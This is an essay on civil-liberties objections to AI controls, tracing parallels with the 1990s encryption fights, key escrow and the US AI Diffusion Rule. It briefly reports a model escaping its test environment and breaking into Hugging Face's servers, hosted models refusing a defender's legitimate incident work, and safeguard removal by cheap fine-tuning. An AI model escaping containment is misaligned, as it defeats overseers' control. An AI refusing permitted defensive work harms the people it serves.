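# Civil-Liberties Objections to AI Controls, from Privacy to Concentration of Power

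## Encryption controls, AI controls and the liberties in question

Civil-liberties objections to AI controls are arguments that limits on artificial intelligence deprive people of a freedom worth defending, even when the limits serve public safety. AI controls are government rules, or company rules adopted for safety, that limit who may build, publish, obtain or use capable AI models. People raised similar objections in the 1990s, when the US government tried to limit strong encryption and programmers, civil-liberties lawyers and software companies fought it in a decade of disputes now known as the crypto wars. The main complaint of these critics was that the limits would open private communication to the state. Many opponents of AI controls object instead that restrictions leave the most capable systems in the hands of a few firms and governments.

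### Encryption and the controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a long secret number, so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper facing a well-designed cipher can do little better than try every possible key, so longer keys are much harder to find: each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many to search. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days, using idle computers.

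Until the 1970s, both parties had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, which in practice limited strong encryption mostly to governments, armies and banks. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this. In public-key encryption, each person has two linked keys, publishing one and keeping the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it, so strangers can write to each other in secret.

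This worried the US government because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign traffic and its police wanted wiretaps to keep working. It tried a different kind of control for each problem.

US export law classed encryption software as a munition, so a company needed the government's permission to sell it abroad. From 1992, the government readily gave permission only for products with keys of about 40 bits. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but a firm that wanted to sell one product worldwide had a reason to build the weak version for everybody. Officials also considered posting a program on the internet an export, because foreigners could download it.

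Key escrow was the answer to the second worry. Under an escrow scheme, the user's messages are encrypted as usual, but an agency or an approved company holds a copy of the key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap ask the holder for the copy and use it to decrypt what they intercept. The cipher can be of any strength because the police don't have to break it.

The main events ran as follows.

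- 1991: Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free public-key program for email and files. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet.
- 1993: The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license. Prosecutors dropped it in 1996 and never charged him. In April 1993 the White House also proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone-encryption chip with key escrow built in.
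- 1995: Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government over the licensing rules.
- 1996: President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a later name for much the same idea as escrow.
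- 1998: The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. By the end of the year the government had dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit exports.
- 2000: In January the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let people post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government.

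The Commerce Department still cites Clinton's 1996 order as one of the legal authorities for its export regulations, including several of the parts it amended in 2025 to cover AI models, according to the unofficial copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

The AI counterpart to an encryption program is a model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export licensing, explained how weights are produced in the background to its 2025 rule. Developers first design the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turn a user's input into an output. At this stage the output is nearly meaningless. They then train the model on huge quantities of data, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the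 results are good. The weights are the valuable part because architectures and supporting code are often already public, or are easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train.

Anyone who has a model's weights and the software to run them has a working model, and can copy it at almost no cost. The bureau feared that a thief could instantly send stolen weights anywhere in the world. PGP spread in much the same way.

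Most people use AI models that run on a provider's servers. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it, the user sends a prompt over the internet and gets back a reply, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. This puts the provider in a strong position, since it can read what users send, keep a record, refuse a request or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for instance, keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days. It explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the records help it study "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards.

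An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) distinguishes such models from hosted models accessed remotely and from fully open-source software, since a developer can publish weights and withhold much else. Open weights matter because users no longer depend on a central provider. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of these models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see how they are used. By 2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than two million public models.

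Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they are public. They also lose control of the model's behavior. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safeguards. Hosting a model does not fully prevent this, because some providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. Researchers have used that service to remove a hosted model's safeguards for less than 20 cents.

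### The main kinds of AI control

Governments that want AI controls mostly justify them by the risk of misuse. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that AI could put chemical and biological weapons within reach of non-experts, enable powerful cyberattacks and aid mass surveillance. The five main kinds of control differ in what they restrict.

The first is a limit on publishing weights. The best-known early case was voluntary. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November. The federal government has discussed a legal limit but has not imposed one. In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy office, recommended that the government collect evidence on open-weight models and compare it with set thresholds to judge when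 the risks would justify a change of approach. A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said policymakers had recently been debating a ban. He signaled that the administration opposed even export controls on such models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

A government can also require approval before release. Under China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of services that are offered to the public and could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, which regulators treat as a condition of launch.

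Access by vetted identity is narrower. The model is available only to people or organizations that a company or a government has checked. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reported that in mid-2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved.

Export controls on AI come in two forms. A government can require a license to transfer a model's weights, as the United States set out to do in January 2025. It can also require a license merely to use a hosted model, as the United States did in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

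The last kind of control restricts the chips and cloud computing that developers need to train and run models, rather than the models themselves. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. The government sought to close this gap with a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since November 19, 2026, data centers have needed a license to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

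### The US rule on model weights of January 2025

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the list of items that need an export license. The details of that entry matter to much of the later argument.

The entry covered the weights of closed models, whose developers had not published them, if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the bureau used the amount of computation as a rough proxy for a model's capability. Key length had played a similar role in the encryption rules, but the computation threshold could move because the rule did not cover closed models trained with less computation than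 it would take to match the best published model. Each better open-weight release could therefore free some closed models from the license requirement.

Sending model weights above the threshold to any foreign country required a license, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. For companies based anywhere else, the bureau would presume that a license should be denied. The rule also covered weights produced abroad in data centers that used controlled American chips.

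The rule exempted published weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security described as consistent with its general practice. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the accompanying White House fact sheet, stressed that the rule did nothing to inhibit the publication of open weights. The rule also placed no new restrictions on using even the most advanced models through apps or programming interfaces, so a foreign customer of a hosted model would have noticed no difference. It restricted who could hold a copy of a closed frontier model ("frontier" models are the most capable in existence at a given time).

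The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the offense to dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier, but did not cite civil liberties.

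The rule was rescinded in practice but not quite in law, though many accounts, including the Harvard Law Review essay, describe it as rescinded. A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the Commerce Department had not taken the formal steps to repeal it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and still legally in effect, though the department was acting as if it were gone.

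### Four liberties that a control can touch

People who object to a control in the name of liberty may have quite different liberties in mind.

Privacy is the most familiar of these liberties. Key escrow affects it directly because it gives a third party the means to read private messages. An AI control affects privacy if, for example, it requires the provider of a hosted model to record what users ask. The privacy argument is that a control is wrong because it exposes people's communications or thoughts to the state.

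Freedom of expression is the freedom to say and publish things. A programmer who needs a license to post source code can object on these grounds even if nobody reads her private messages. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, meaning a rule that forbids publication in advance or makes it depend on permission, and American courts are especially suspicious of these rules. It is much less clear whether a file of model weights counts as expression at all.

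Freedom of association and dissent covers what people do together, including against their own government. It depends on privacy but is a separate liberty. A government can use a list of who writes to whom to break up an opposition group, even if it can't read the messages. A rule that people must prove their identity before using an AI model also creates a list of who uses it.

The fourth liberty is freedom from concentrated power. Political philosophers call it domination when one person is subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. Suppose nobody reads your messages and you may publish what you like and join any group you please, but one company or ministry decides who gets to use a technology everyone depends on. You would still have the first three liberties, but you would be subject to that company's or ministry's power. The concentration argument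 is that a control is wrong because it leaves a powerful capability in the hands of a few firms or governments.

Opponents of the encryption controls relied mainly on the first three liberties, especially privacy, while many opponents of AI controls now rely on the fourth. This raises the questions of how the shift changes the argument from liberty and whether the new argument is as strong as the old one.

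## Privacy and dissent in the case against encryption controls

The peace activists, anarchists, lawyers and software companies who fought the encryption controls had different reasons, but most relied on a privacy argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. People are entitled to talk to each other in private.
2. Electronic communication takes this privacy away unless people can encrypt what they send.
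3. Key escrow and short keys leave everyone's messages open to the state, including the messages of people whom nobody suspects of anything.
4. People who know that the state can read their messages are less willing to dissent or to organize.
5. So the controls wrong each user directly.

The conclusion follows from the first three premises alone. If people are entitled to private conversation and a control takes it away, the control wrongs them even if they behave as before. The claim about dissent explains why the wrong is serious, and it gives people with no secrets a reason to care.

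### Private conversation on electronic networks

Zimmermann's *Why I Wrote PGP* (1991, updated 1999) observes that the framers of the US Constitution had no need to mention private conversation, because anyone who wanted to talk privately could walk out behind the barn. He calls private conversation a natural right because the technology of the time guaranteed it.

The fact that an eighteenth-century government could not listen in on conversations is a weak basis for a right, because it does not show that listening in would have been wrong. Zimmermann's argument from consistency is better. People with nothing to hide still put their letters in envelopes, and they still expect the police to get a warrant before searching a house. If everybody else used postcards, the few who used envelopes would look suspicious. Zimmermann wanted people to encrypt all their email so that encryption would not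 single anyone out.

Eric Hughes was a founder of the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who began meeting in 1992 and tried to protect privacy by writing software and giving it away. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), he defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world" and distinguished it from secrecy. Someone who pays cash for a magazine withholds her name because she has no reason to give it, not because she is hiding anything. By this definition, a person whose key sits in a government safe has lost some privacy even if nobody ever uses the key, because she no longer controls who can read her messages. The law professor Michael Froomkin went further in *The Metaphor Is the Key* (1995), writing that people who cannot keep secrets lose the capacity to distinguish themselves from others.

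Zimmermann's claim about electronic communication is mostly that labor, more than any law, had kept surveillance small, and that computers were removing that labor. Anyone who wants to read paper mail has to intercept each letter, steam it open and read it, so governments did this only in cases that seemed important. A computer can scan email for keywords automatically, without anyone noticing. Zimmermann compared the old method to fishing with a hook and line and the new one to driftnet fishing.

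Zimmermann expected the same to happen to phone calls. In 1994 Congress required phone companies to build wiretapping ports into their switches. By his account, the FBI then asked for enough capacity to tap 1 percent of all calls in major American cities at once, when courts were authorizing only about a thousand wiretaps a year. Congress refused, but he thought the request revealed what the bureau wanted.

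Few people in the debate denied that unencrypted messages could be intercepted. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, cited a warning from the government's counterintelligence center that foreign spies were intercepting corporate faxes through state-owned phone companies. People disagreed about whether Americans should have encryption that their own government could not get through.

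### How the Clipper chip worked

Whether escrow exposes everyone depends on how it works, and Clipper was the most fully worked-out scheme. *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes it in detail. Denning was a computer scientist at Georgetown University who reviewed the system for the government. Smid managed the program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

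In a secure facility, a machine gave each new chip a serial number and its own 80-bit device key. A computer also split the key into two components, each 80 bits long. The two components together give the key, but one alone reveals nothing about it, so a thief with a single component would still have to try all 2^80 possibilities. NIST and an office of the Treasury Department each kept one component of every key, encrypted, on floppy disks in safes.

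When one Clipper phone called another, the two agreed on an 80-bit session key, used only for that call, and encrypted both sides of the conversation with it. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum, and the session key encrypted with the chip's device key. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

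Police with a court order for a wiretap would intercept the encrypted call and feed it to a decryption device, which used the family key to read the chip's serial number. They would send this number to both agencies with a certification that the wiretap was lawful, and a government attorney had to confirm it. Officers from each agency would then bring their components to the police. The decryption device would combine them into the device key, use this to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call. The planners wanted the final system to do all this within two hours. When the court's authorization ran out, the police had to erase the device key and confirm this to both agencies.

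These were serious safeguards. An abuser would have had to corrupt or deceive two agencies, and nobody needed to see a key. But a device key could decrypt every call the phone made or received, including calls recorded before the court order or after it expired. The time limit on access came from the rule about erasing the key, the audit records, and the honesty of the people who kept them, not from the mathematics.

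Users also had to trust a cipher they could not examine. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it, and the government kept it secret so that nobody could build compatible phones without the escrow feature. Outside experts, including Denning, reviewed the cipher and found no significant risk of a hidden way in.

The access field was weaker. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try one access field after another until the chip accepted one as valid. With a 16-bit checksum, this takes about 65,000 tries, or 42 minutes on the prototype card he tested. The user could then use the government's strong cipher while sending an access field that was useless to the police. Denning and Smid replied that the trick was too slow for phone calls and that production versions of the card would block it.

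NIST made Clipper a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. Its notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), lists 298 comments from industry and individuals, nearly all of them hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and submitted 225 of these, so they reflect its campaign more than public opinion. Ten industry organizations and 199 individuals worried about individual rights. About as many wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step toward banning other encryption. Even more complained that the government had not explained how the escrow system would work or who would hold the keys. NIST answered that nobody had to use the standard and that the administration would not propose laws to limit encryption.

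The fear of a ban had some basis. In August 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, obtained government files through a freedom-of-information request. The files showed that the FBI had concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the government outlawed the alternatives, according to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, an MIT course page. The FBI later proposed banning the manufacture or distribution of encryption products that lacked police access, though the journalist Declan McCullagh reported that the bill had stalled in Congress.

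Clipper sold badly. The National Research Council found that AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone devices by early 1996, and that some of those had no Clipper chip. The Clipper-only model sold mainly to government customers.

### Dissent and the use of PGP by human rights workers

Courts ordered about a thousand wiretaps a year nationwide, so most Clipper users could have been fairly sure that nobody would ever listen to them. Zimmermann argued that they should still mind, because governments tend to monitor their political opponents. The FBI's COINTELPRO program had spied on the civil rights and antiwar movements, and the bureau had wiretapped Martin Luther King's phone. In *The Early Roots of PGP*, Zimmermann traced the idea for his program to 1984, when he was working for the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign and wanted to protect grassroots political groups at home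 and human rights abroad.

The best evidence that people used PGP in this way comes from Guatemala. Patrick Ball, who built databases for human rights groups at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, trained activists there to use the program. In a signed letter to Zimmermann, included in *Letters to Phil from human rights groups*, Ball (1999) reported that all four of the country's big human rights monitoring projects had used it. One project encrypted its databases every night because they contained witnesses' names and a death squad might attack the office. The UN mission's field offices used PGP to send reports over public phone lines. The Catholic Church's project used it to write to researchers abroad about investigations whose existence was dangerous to reveal. In April 1998, days after that project published its report, killers murdered its director, Bishop Juan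 José Gerardi. Ball thought that if the killers had learned of the investigations earlier, they might have struck before the report came out and killed more people. In 2001 a Guatemalan court convicted three army men and a priest of the murder.

Zimmermann published other letters without the writers' names. A human rights worker in the Balkans described police raids on the group's offices and had spent 13 days in prison for refusing to reveal PGP passphrases. Armed men also searched the group's office in Hungary for a woman in hiding but could not open her encrypted files. In a 2000 letter from Stockholm, the writer said that a brother, a guerrilla in Kosovo, believed PGP had saved hundreds of fighters' lives. These letters came from grateful users writing to the program's inventor, and nobody can check the anonymous ones. The Kosovo letter also shows how hard it is for any government to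 decide who may have strong encryption, since the Serbian authorities would have called the same fighters terrorists.

Ball gave similar evidence under oath in January 1997, when the American Civil Liberties Union challenged a Georgia law against using false names online. *Affidavit of Patrick Ball in ACLU v. Miller* explains that encrypting messages is often not enough, because the addresses stay visible. If a law firm in a repressive country often writes to Amnesty International, the police can guess what kind of work it does without reading the messages. Human rights groups therefore sent email through anonymous remailers, computers that remove the sender's address and pass the message on. This evidence concerns association more than private speech, and it shows how a rule against anonymity can do harm even where encryption is legal.

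This evidence supports the claim that in some countries, people could die if the wrong person read a file. That claim is narrower and more serious than the premise that surveillance discourages dissent, an effect the evidence doesn't measure. Americans in the 1990s did not face death squads, so the evidence applies only partly to domestic wiretapping. But American controls also affected people abroad. The Guatemalan groups wanted to use PGP legally, so they arranged for people to bring it from Europe on floppy disks. Ball also told McCullagh that such groups had reason to fear escrow, because the CIA or the Defense Department might share the keys with friendly foreign governments.

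### The case for lawful access

Denning (1994), in *Encryption and Law Enforcement*, granted that encryption protects information from illegal access but worried that it also blocks lawful interception. She and Smid called court-authorized wiretaps essential for solving many serious crimes, including terrorism, drug trafficking and public corruption. In 1995, she said it would be "folly" to let technology completely override this ability, in a comment archived in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions. She thought it safer to build in access and rely on laws and procedural checks to govern its use.

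Denning's argument is stronger than many of her critics allowed. Courts could already authorize wiretaps, so in her view escrow gave the state no new power, while encryption without escrow would take away a power it already had without a vote in Congress. Clipper would also have made its users safer from thieves and foreign spies than most people were at the time. Its 80-bit keys had about 17 million times as many possible values as the 56-bit keys of the existing federal standard. Clipper users would have been no more exposed to a court-ordered wiretap than anyone with an ordinary telephone.

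Denning and Zimmermann started from different baselines. Denning started from the wiretapping powers police had in her day and asked why they should lose them. Zimmermann started from a time when people could talk privately behind a barn and no court order could recover what they had said. He saw telephones and email as a long loss of that privacy, which encryption could finally reverse. He also denied that anyone could preserve the status quo, because surveillance was getting cheaper every year. Neither baseline is obviously right, but Denning's needs some assurance that wiretapping will stay rare once computers do the monitoring, and she could offer only legal safeguards.

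The FBI based its argument on particular criminals. Its director, Louis Freeh, told senators in 1997 about Ramzi Yousef, who planned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and kept encrypted files about a plot against American airliners. Clipper was for telephone calls, so it would not have opened those files, though a broader escrow rule might have. Robert Litt (1998), in *Privacy in a Digital Age*, acknowledged to senators on behalf of the Justice Department that encryption could help prevent crime by protecting data.

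The obvious reply was that terrorists and drug dealers would not buy a phone to which the government held the keys. Denning admitted in 1995 that this was an important objection. (Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, makes the same point against AI safety rules in *America Should Out-Open China*.) Supporters of Clipper could answer that criminals often use whatever is convenient, that plenty of them talked on ordinary phones despite knowing about wiretaps, and that many would use Clipper without thinking if it became the usual choice. Escrow might have caught careless criminals, but careful ones could have kept using PGP unless the government banned it. Voluntary escrow would miss some of the most dangerous people, and making it compulsory would take private encryption away from everybody else.

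The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made a more general case in *The Limits of Privacy* (1999). He was a communitarian who thought Americans had come to put individual rights too far above the common good. He proposed that a society should limit privacy only to meet a serious and well-documented threat, and only if it had no other way to meet it. It should then intrude as little as possible and deal with the side effects. Etzioni thought that giving the authorities access to encryption keys could pass this test. His conditions are sensible, and an opponent of escrow could accept all of them. Whether escrow met them was a factual question, and the two major expert reports of the period suggested that it did not, at least not yet.

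Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had clearance to see classified evidence, and they concluded that people could debate encryption policy reasonably without it. This mattered because participants had often appealed to secrets they could not share. The committee accepted that encryption would seriously impair some criminal investigations, but it thought it misleading to set privacy against public safety, since encryption also prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets.

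The committee recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States and that the government should gradually relax export controls. It warned that a ban on encryption without escrow would almost certainly raise constitutional questions about free speech, which Bernstein's lawsuit was already testing for source code. It advised the government to try escrow for its own communications first, and judged that promoting it aggressively to others was "not appropriate at this time". Nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the police's most serious problems. The committee preferred to fund new investigative techniques and to consider criminal penalties for using encryption to commit a federal crime, which would punish offenders without restricting other users.

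The committee's words "at this time" left room for a stronger push if encrypted communications became a significant problem for the police. Its report is therefore good evidence against Clipper, but it does not support an absolute right to encryption.

Eleven cryptographers and computer security experts, including Diffie and Blaze, argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) that any system giving governments quick and secret access to keys would make encryption less secure for all its users, whoever held the keys. They deliberately left political questions aside, and their objection did not depend on a theory of rights.

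They argue that an escrow agent keeps in one place the keys to what many people most want to protect. A criminal who might not bother to attack one user has good reason to attack the agent, and so does a foreign intelligence service. The agent's employees can also abuse their access or give in to blackmail. Splitting the keys, as Clipper did, reduces the danger but costs more, and somebody still has to recombine them for the police. The Commerce Department also wanted agents to answer requests within two hours, day or night, and more than 17,000 American police agencies might send them. An agent with two hours to check an unfamiliar officer's identity and court order will sometimes make a mistake.

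Escrow also destroys what cryptographers call forward secrecy. Two phones can create a new key for each call and erase it when the call ends. After that, nobody can decrypt a recording of the call, not even the people who made it. With escrow, someone has to keep a means of recovering the key, so anyone who steals it years later can decrypt the recording.

The risk of theft made the privacy argument much stronger. Someone who trusts her government completely, and accepts everything Denning and Etzioni wrote about wiretaps, can still object to escrow because someone else might steal the keys. Abelson and colleagues argued from experience with other secure systems, since nobody had built escrow on the scale the government wanted. In November 2024 the FBI confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American phone companies and copied information subject to court-ordered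 police requests. The systems involved handled wiretaps rather than escrowed keys, but the breach supports the argument because they had the kind of weakness the paper described.

### Fear of state power in the privacy argument

Zimmermann wrote that the government knew how pivotal cryptography would be in its "power relationship with its people". For the same reason, he would not accept the promise that wiretaps would require a warrant. He argued that surveillance equipment can last for generations, while laws can change overnight after an election or a bombing. A wiretapping system that is harmless under one government may be dangerous under the next one to inherit it. He thought widespread use of PGP would help preserve democracy.

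Some of the people who wrote to NIST said more bluntly that the government could not be trusted to run the system. Even in their technical paper, Abelson and colleagues warned of "new concentrations of decryption information" and considered the possibility of a government using its access to help its own country's companies.

Most of these critics wanted to protect privacy because of the state's power. The state could already arrest and tax people, and if it could also read their letters, it could find its opponents before they organized. These critics wanted each person to hold her own encryption key. Jerry Berman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, took this view in his Senate testimony, *How Current U.S. Encryption Policy Fails to Meet the Needs* (1996). He preferred decentralized solutions in the hands of users to centralized government mandates. Hughes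 did not expect governments or corporations to grant people privacy out of kindness. He wanted programmers to write encryption software themselves and give it to everybody.

Timothy May, another founder of the cypherpunks, went much further. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, drafted in 1988, May (1992) predicted that people would soon be able to do business without ever learning each other's legal names, and that this would change the state's ability to tax and regulate them. He welcomed the prospect partly because it would weaken the state, although he admitted that it would let people trade in national secrets and even create markets for assassination. Denning defended escrow partly to avoid the future May described. A reader could accept everything Zimmermann wrote about private letters and reject May's conclusion, since a government can respect private conversation and still collect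 taxes.

Some people also resented the government's old hold on cryptography. eWeek's *Safe Haven* gave this resentment as the reason Diffie and Zimmermann took up the subject. They did not need to match the NSA to get what they wanted. Even with more mathematicians and faster computers than anybody else, the agency could not read an ordinary person's email by breaking the cipher, as long as the cipher was sound and the key was long enough.

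## The argument that AI controls concentrate power

A sound cipher protects a person's email even from the NSA, but in many uses of AI, how well a model serves its user depends on how strong other people's models are. A company with a weak model may lose its customers to a company with a strong one, and someone who uses a weak model to defend a network may lose to a better-equipped attacker. People who make the concentration argument therefore care about who has the best AI, as well as whether ordinary people have any.

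1. AI controls narrow the group of people who may hold or use the most capable AI.
2. The ones left are a few firms and governments.
3. A capability that others lack gives those firms and governments economic, political or coercive power.
4. Such power threatens the liberty of everyone else.
5. The added safety does not justify that loss, or some other measure would provide it while concentrating power less.

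The conclusion that the controls are wrong depends largely on the fifth premise. The first four establish only that controls have a drawback, and a supporter of controls can accept all four and still think the controls worth having.

### The evidence each premise needs

To support the first premise, a critic has to compare a control with what would have happened without it. That comparison shows the premise is plainly true of some controls but barely true of others. A ban on publishing weights would take away models that people could otherwise have downloaded. The AI Diffusion Rule would have taken away much less, since it mostly restricted copies of closed weights that developers had no plans to release. A testing requirement narrows access only if some models fail or some developers can't afford the tests.

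To support the second premise, the critic has to count who is left and measure how far ahead they are. If anyone can download a model that is a few months behind the best one, the leaders' exclusive hold is brief and less valuable. The critic also has to separate the effect of the control from that of cost, since few organizations could afford to train a frontier model even if no law prevented it.

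The third requires more than a firm having the best model, because a provider with several close competitors has little power over customers who can leave. The relevant evidence is whether people can switch at a reasonable price, whether a lead in AI helps its owner build the next model faster, and whether governments with advanced AI can do things to people that they couldn't before.

The fourth premise turns on checks. Courts, voters and competitors can keep a powerful company from doing much harm to anyone's freedom, so a critic needs to show that these are missing or too weak. (Philosophers who see domination itself as a loss of liberty need no evidence of actual abuse.)

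The fifth is the hardest to support, because it requires comparing two kinds of harm that mostly haven't happened yet: the attacks a control might prevent and the abuses of power it might lead to. A critic can avoid some of this guesswork by naming a different measure and showing that it would work about as well.

### Jeremy Howard's essay of 2023

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, gave an early and nearly complete statement of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing powerful models and discussed licensing their developers. He noted that many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI and Google.

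Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore keep people from using them directly and allow only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. But the company running the service still has the full model. Its staff can study and change the weights, train the model further and use it to help build a better one, so their advantage grows.

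Outsiders who wanted the same power would then seek it another way. Howard estimated that training a frontier model would cost about $100 million, which any large company or most governments could afford, and he expected others to steal one through bribery or blackmail. The public would be left with the restricted service, while he feared that the groups with full access "could become more powerful than any state".

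He was just as worried about the regulator. A board that licensed frontier models would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, which would make the board "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Companies would have a strong incentive to try to control it, which is known as regulatory capture when they succeed.

On the fifth premise, Howard argued both that controls would fail and that better measures existed. Weights are easy to copy, and volunteers might train a model together on their home computers, so a government could enforce the rules only by watching what everyone's computer was doing. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it. People would be liable for harm they did with a model. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass an audit first. Governments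 would also secure the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA.

If any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford a frontier model, and thieves could easily copy one, then thousands of organizations would have the technology, which might be bad for everyone else but wouldn't concentrate power in a few hands. The argument that controls concentrate power works better if training costs far more than Howard assumed, but then cost would exclude most people even without a licensing board.

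Howard's alternative also rests on his claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. An incident in 2026 made this harder to believe. Coin Center recounts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during a test of its hacking abilities, escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Rules written for products in hospitals or power stations would not have covered that test, even if, as Howard could reply, testing is a kind of use.

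Coin Center drew a different lesson from the same incident. To investigate the break-in, Hugging Face first tried hosted models, which refused to process the attacker's commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face is a good example of a defender that needed a capable model no provider could restrict. But this is one case, and hosted providers could fix that particular problem by refusing known defenders less often.

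### Power in firms

Critics of AI controls differ over whose power they fear, and the largest group fears companies. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes centralized control of powerful technology as a systemic risk that closed models make worse and that people debating AI safety often ignore. It argues that "decentralizing AI power should be a policy goal in itself", comparable to antitrust, and warns that licensing developers could concentrate the field in the hands of major companies. The essay still favors proportionate regulation and more public investment.

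Controls can strengthen firms in two ways. One is regulatory capture, in which large companies help write rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals may not. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has made this charge about calls for more scrutiny of open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

The other is dependence on a provider. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explains why this matters for civil liberties. He borrows George Orwell's idea that tanks favor despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while muskets favor democracy. Stanley considers the important question about AI to be "Who will AI empower?"

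In Stanley's worst case, one or a handful of organizations control the language models everybody uses. These organizations could shape what people learn through biases too subtle to measure. They could refuse to serve people they disliked, much as credit card companies have blocked payments to sexually oriented businesses and to journalists out of favor with officials. They would probably also record what users ask and upload, including conversations about their mental health, so privacy is still part of his argument, as one of the things people lose to a powerful provider. He thinks all this could happen even if AI stopped improving.

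Stanley explains more fully than Howard how power over AI would limit other people's freedom, but he says little about safety controls. He expects the outcome to depend on how much training costs, whether people can run good models on their own computers, and how well open research does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly warns that a few big companies could end up controlling AI, because it needs so much computing power and because rival systems often don't work together. It also says that copyright licensing deals make it harder for smaller developers to compete. Both support open models, but anyone who cites them against a particular AI control still has to show that the control makes concentration worse.

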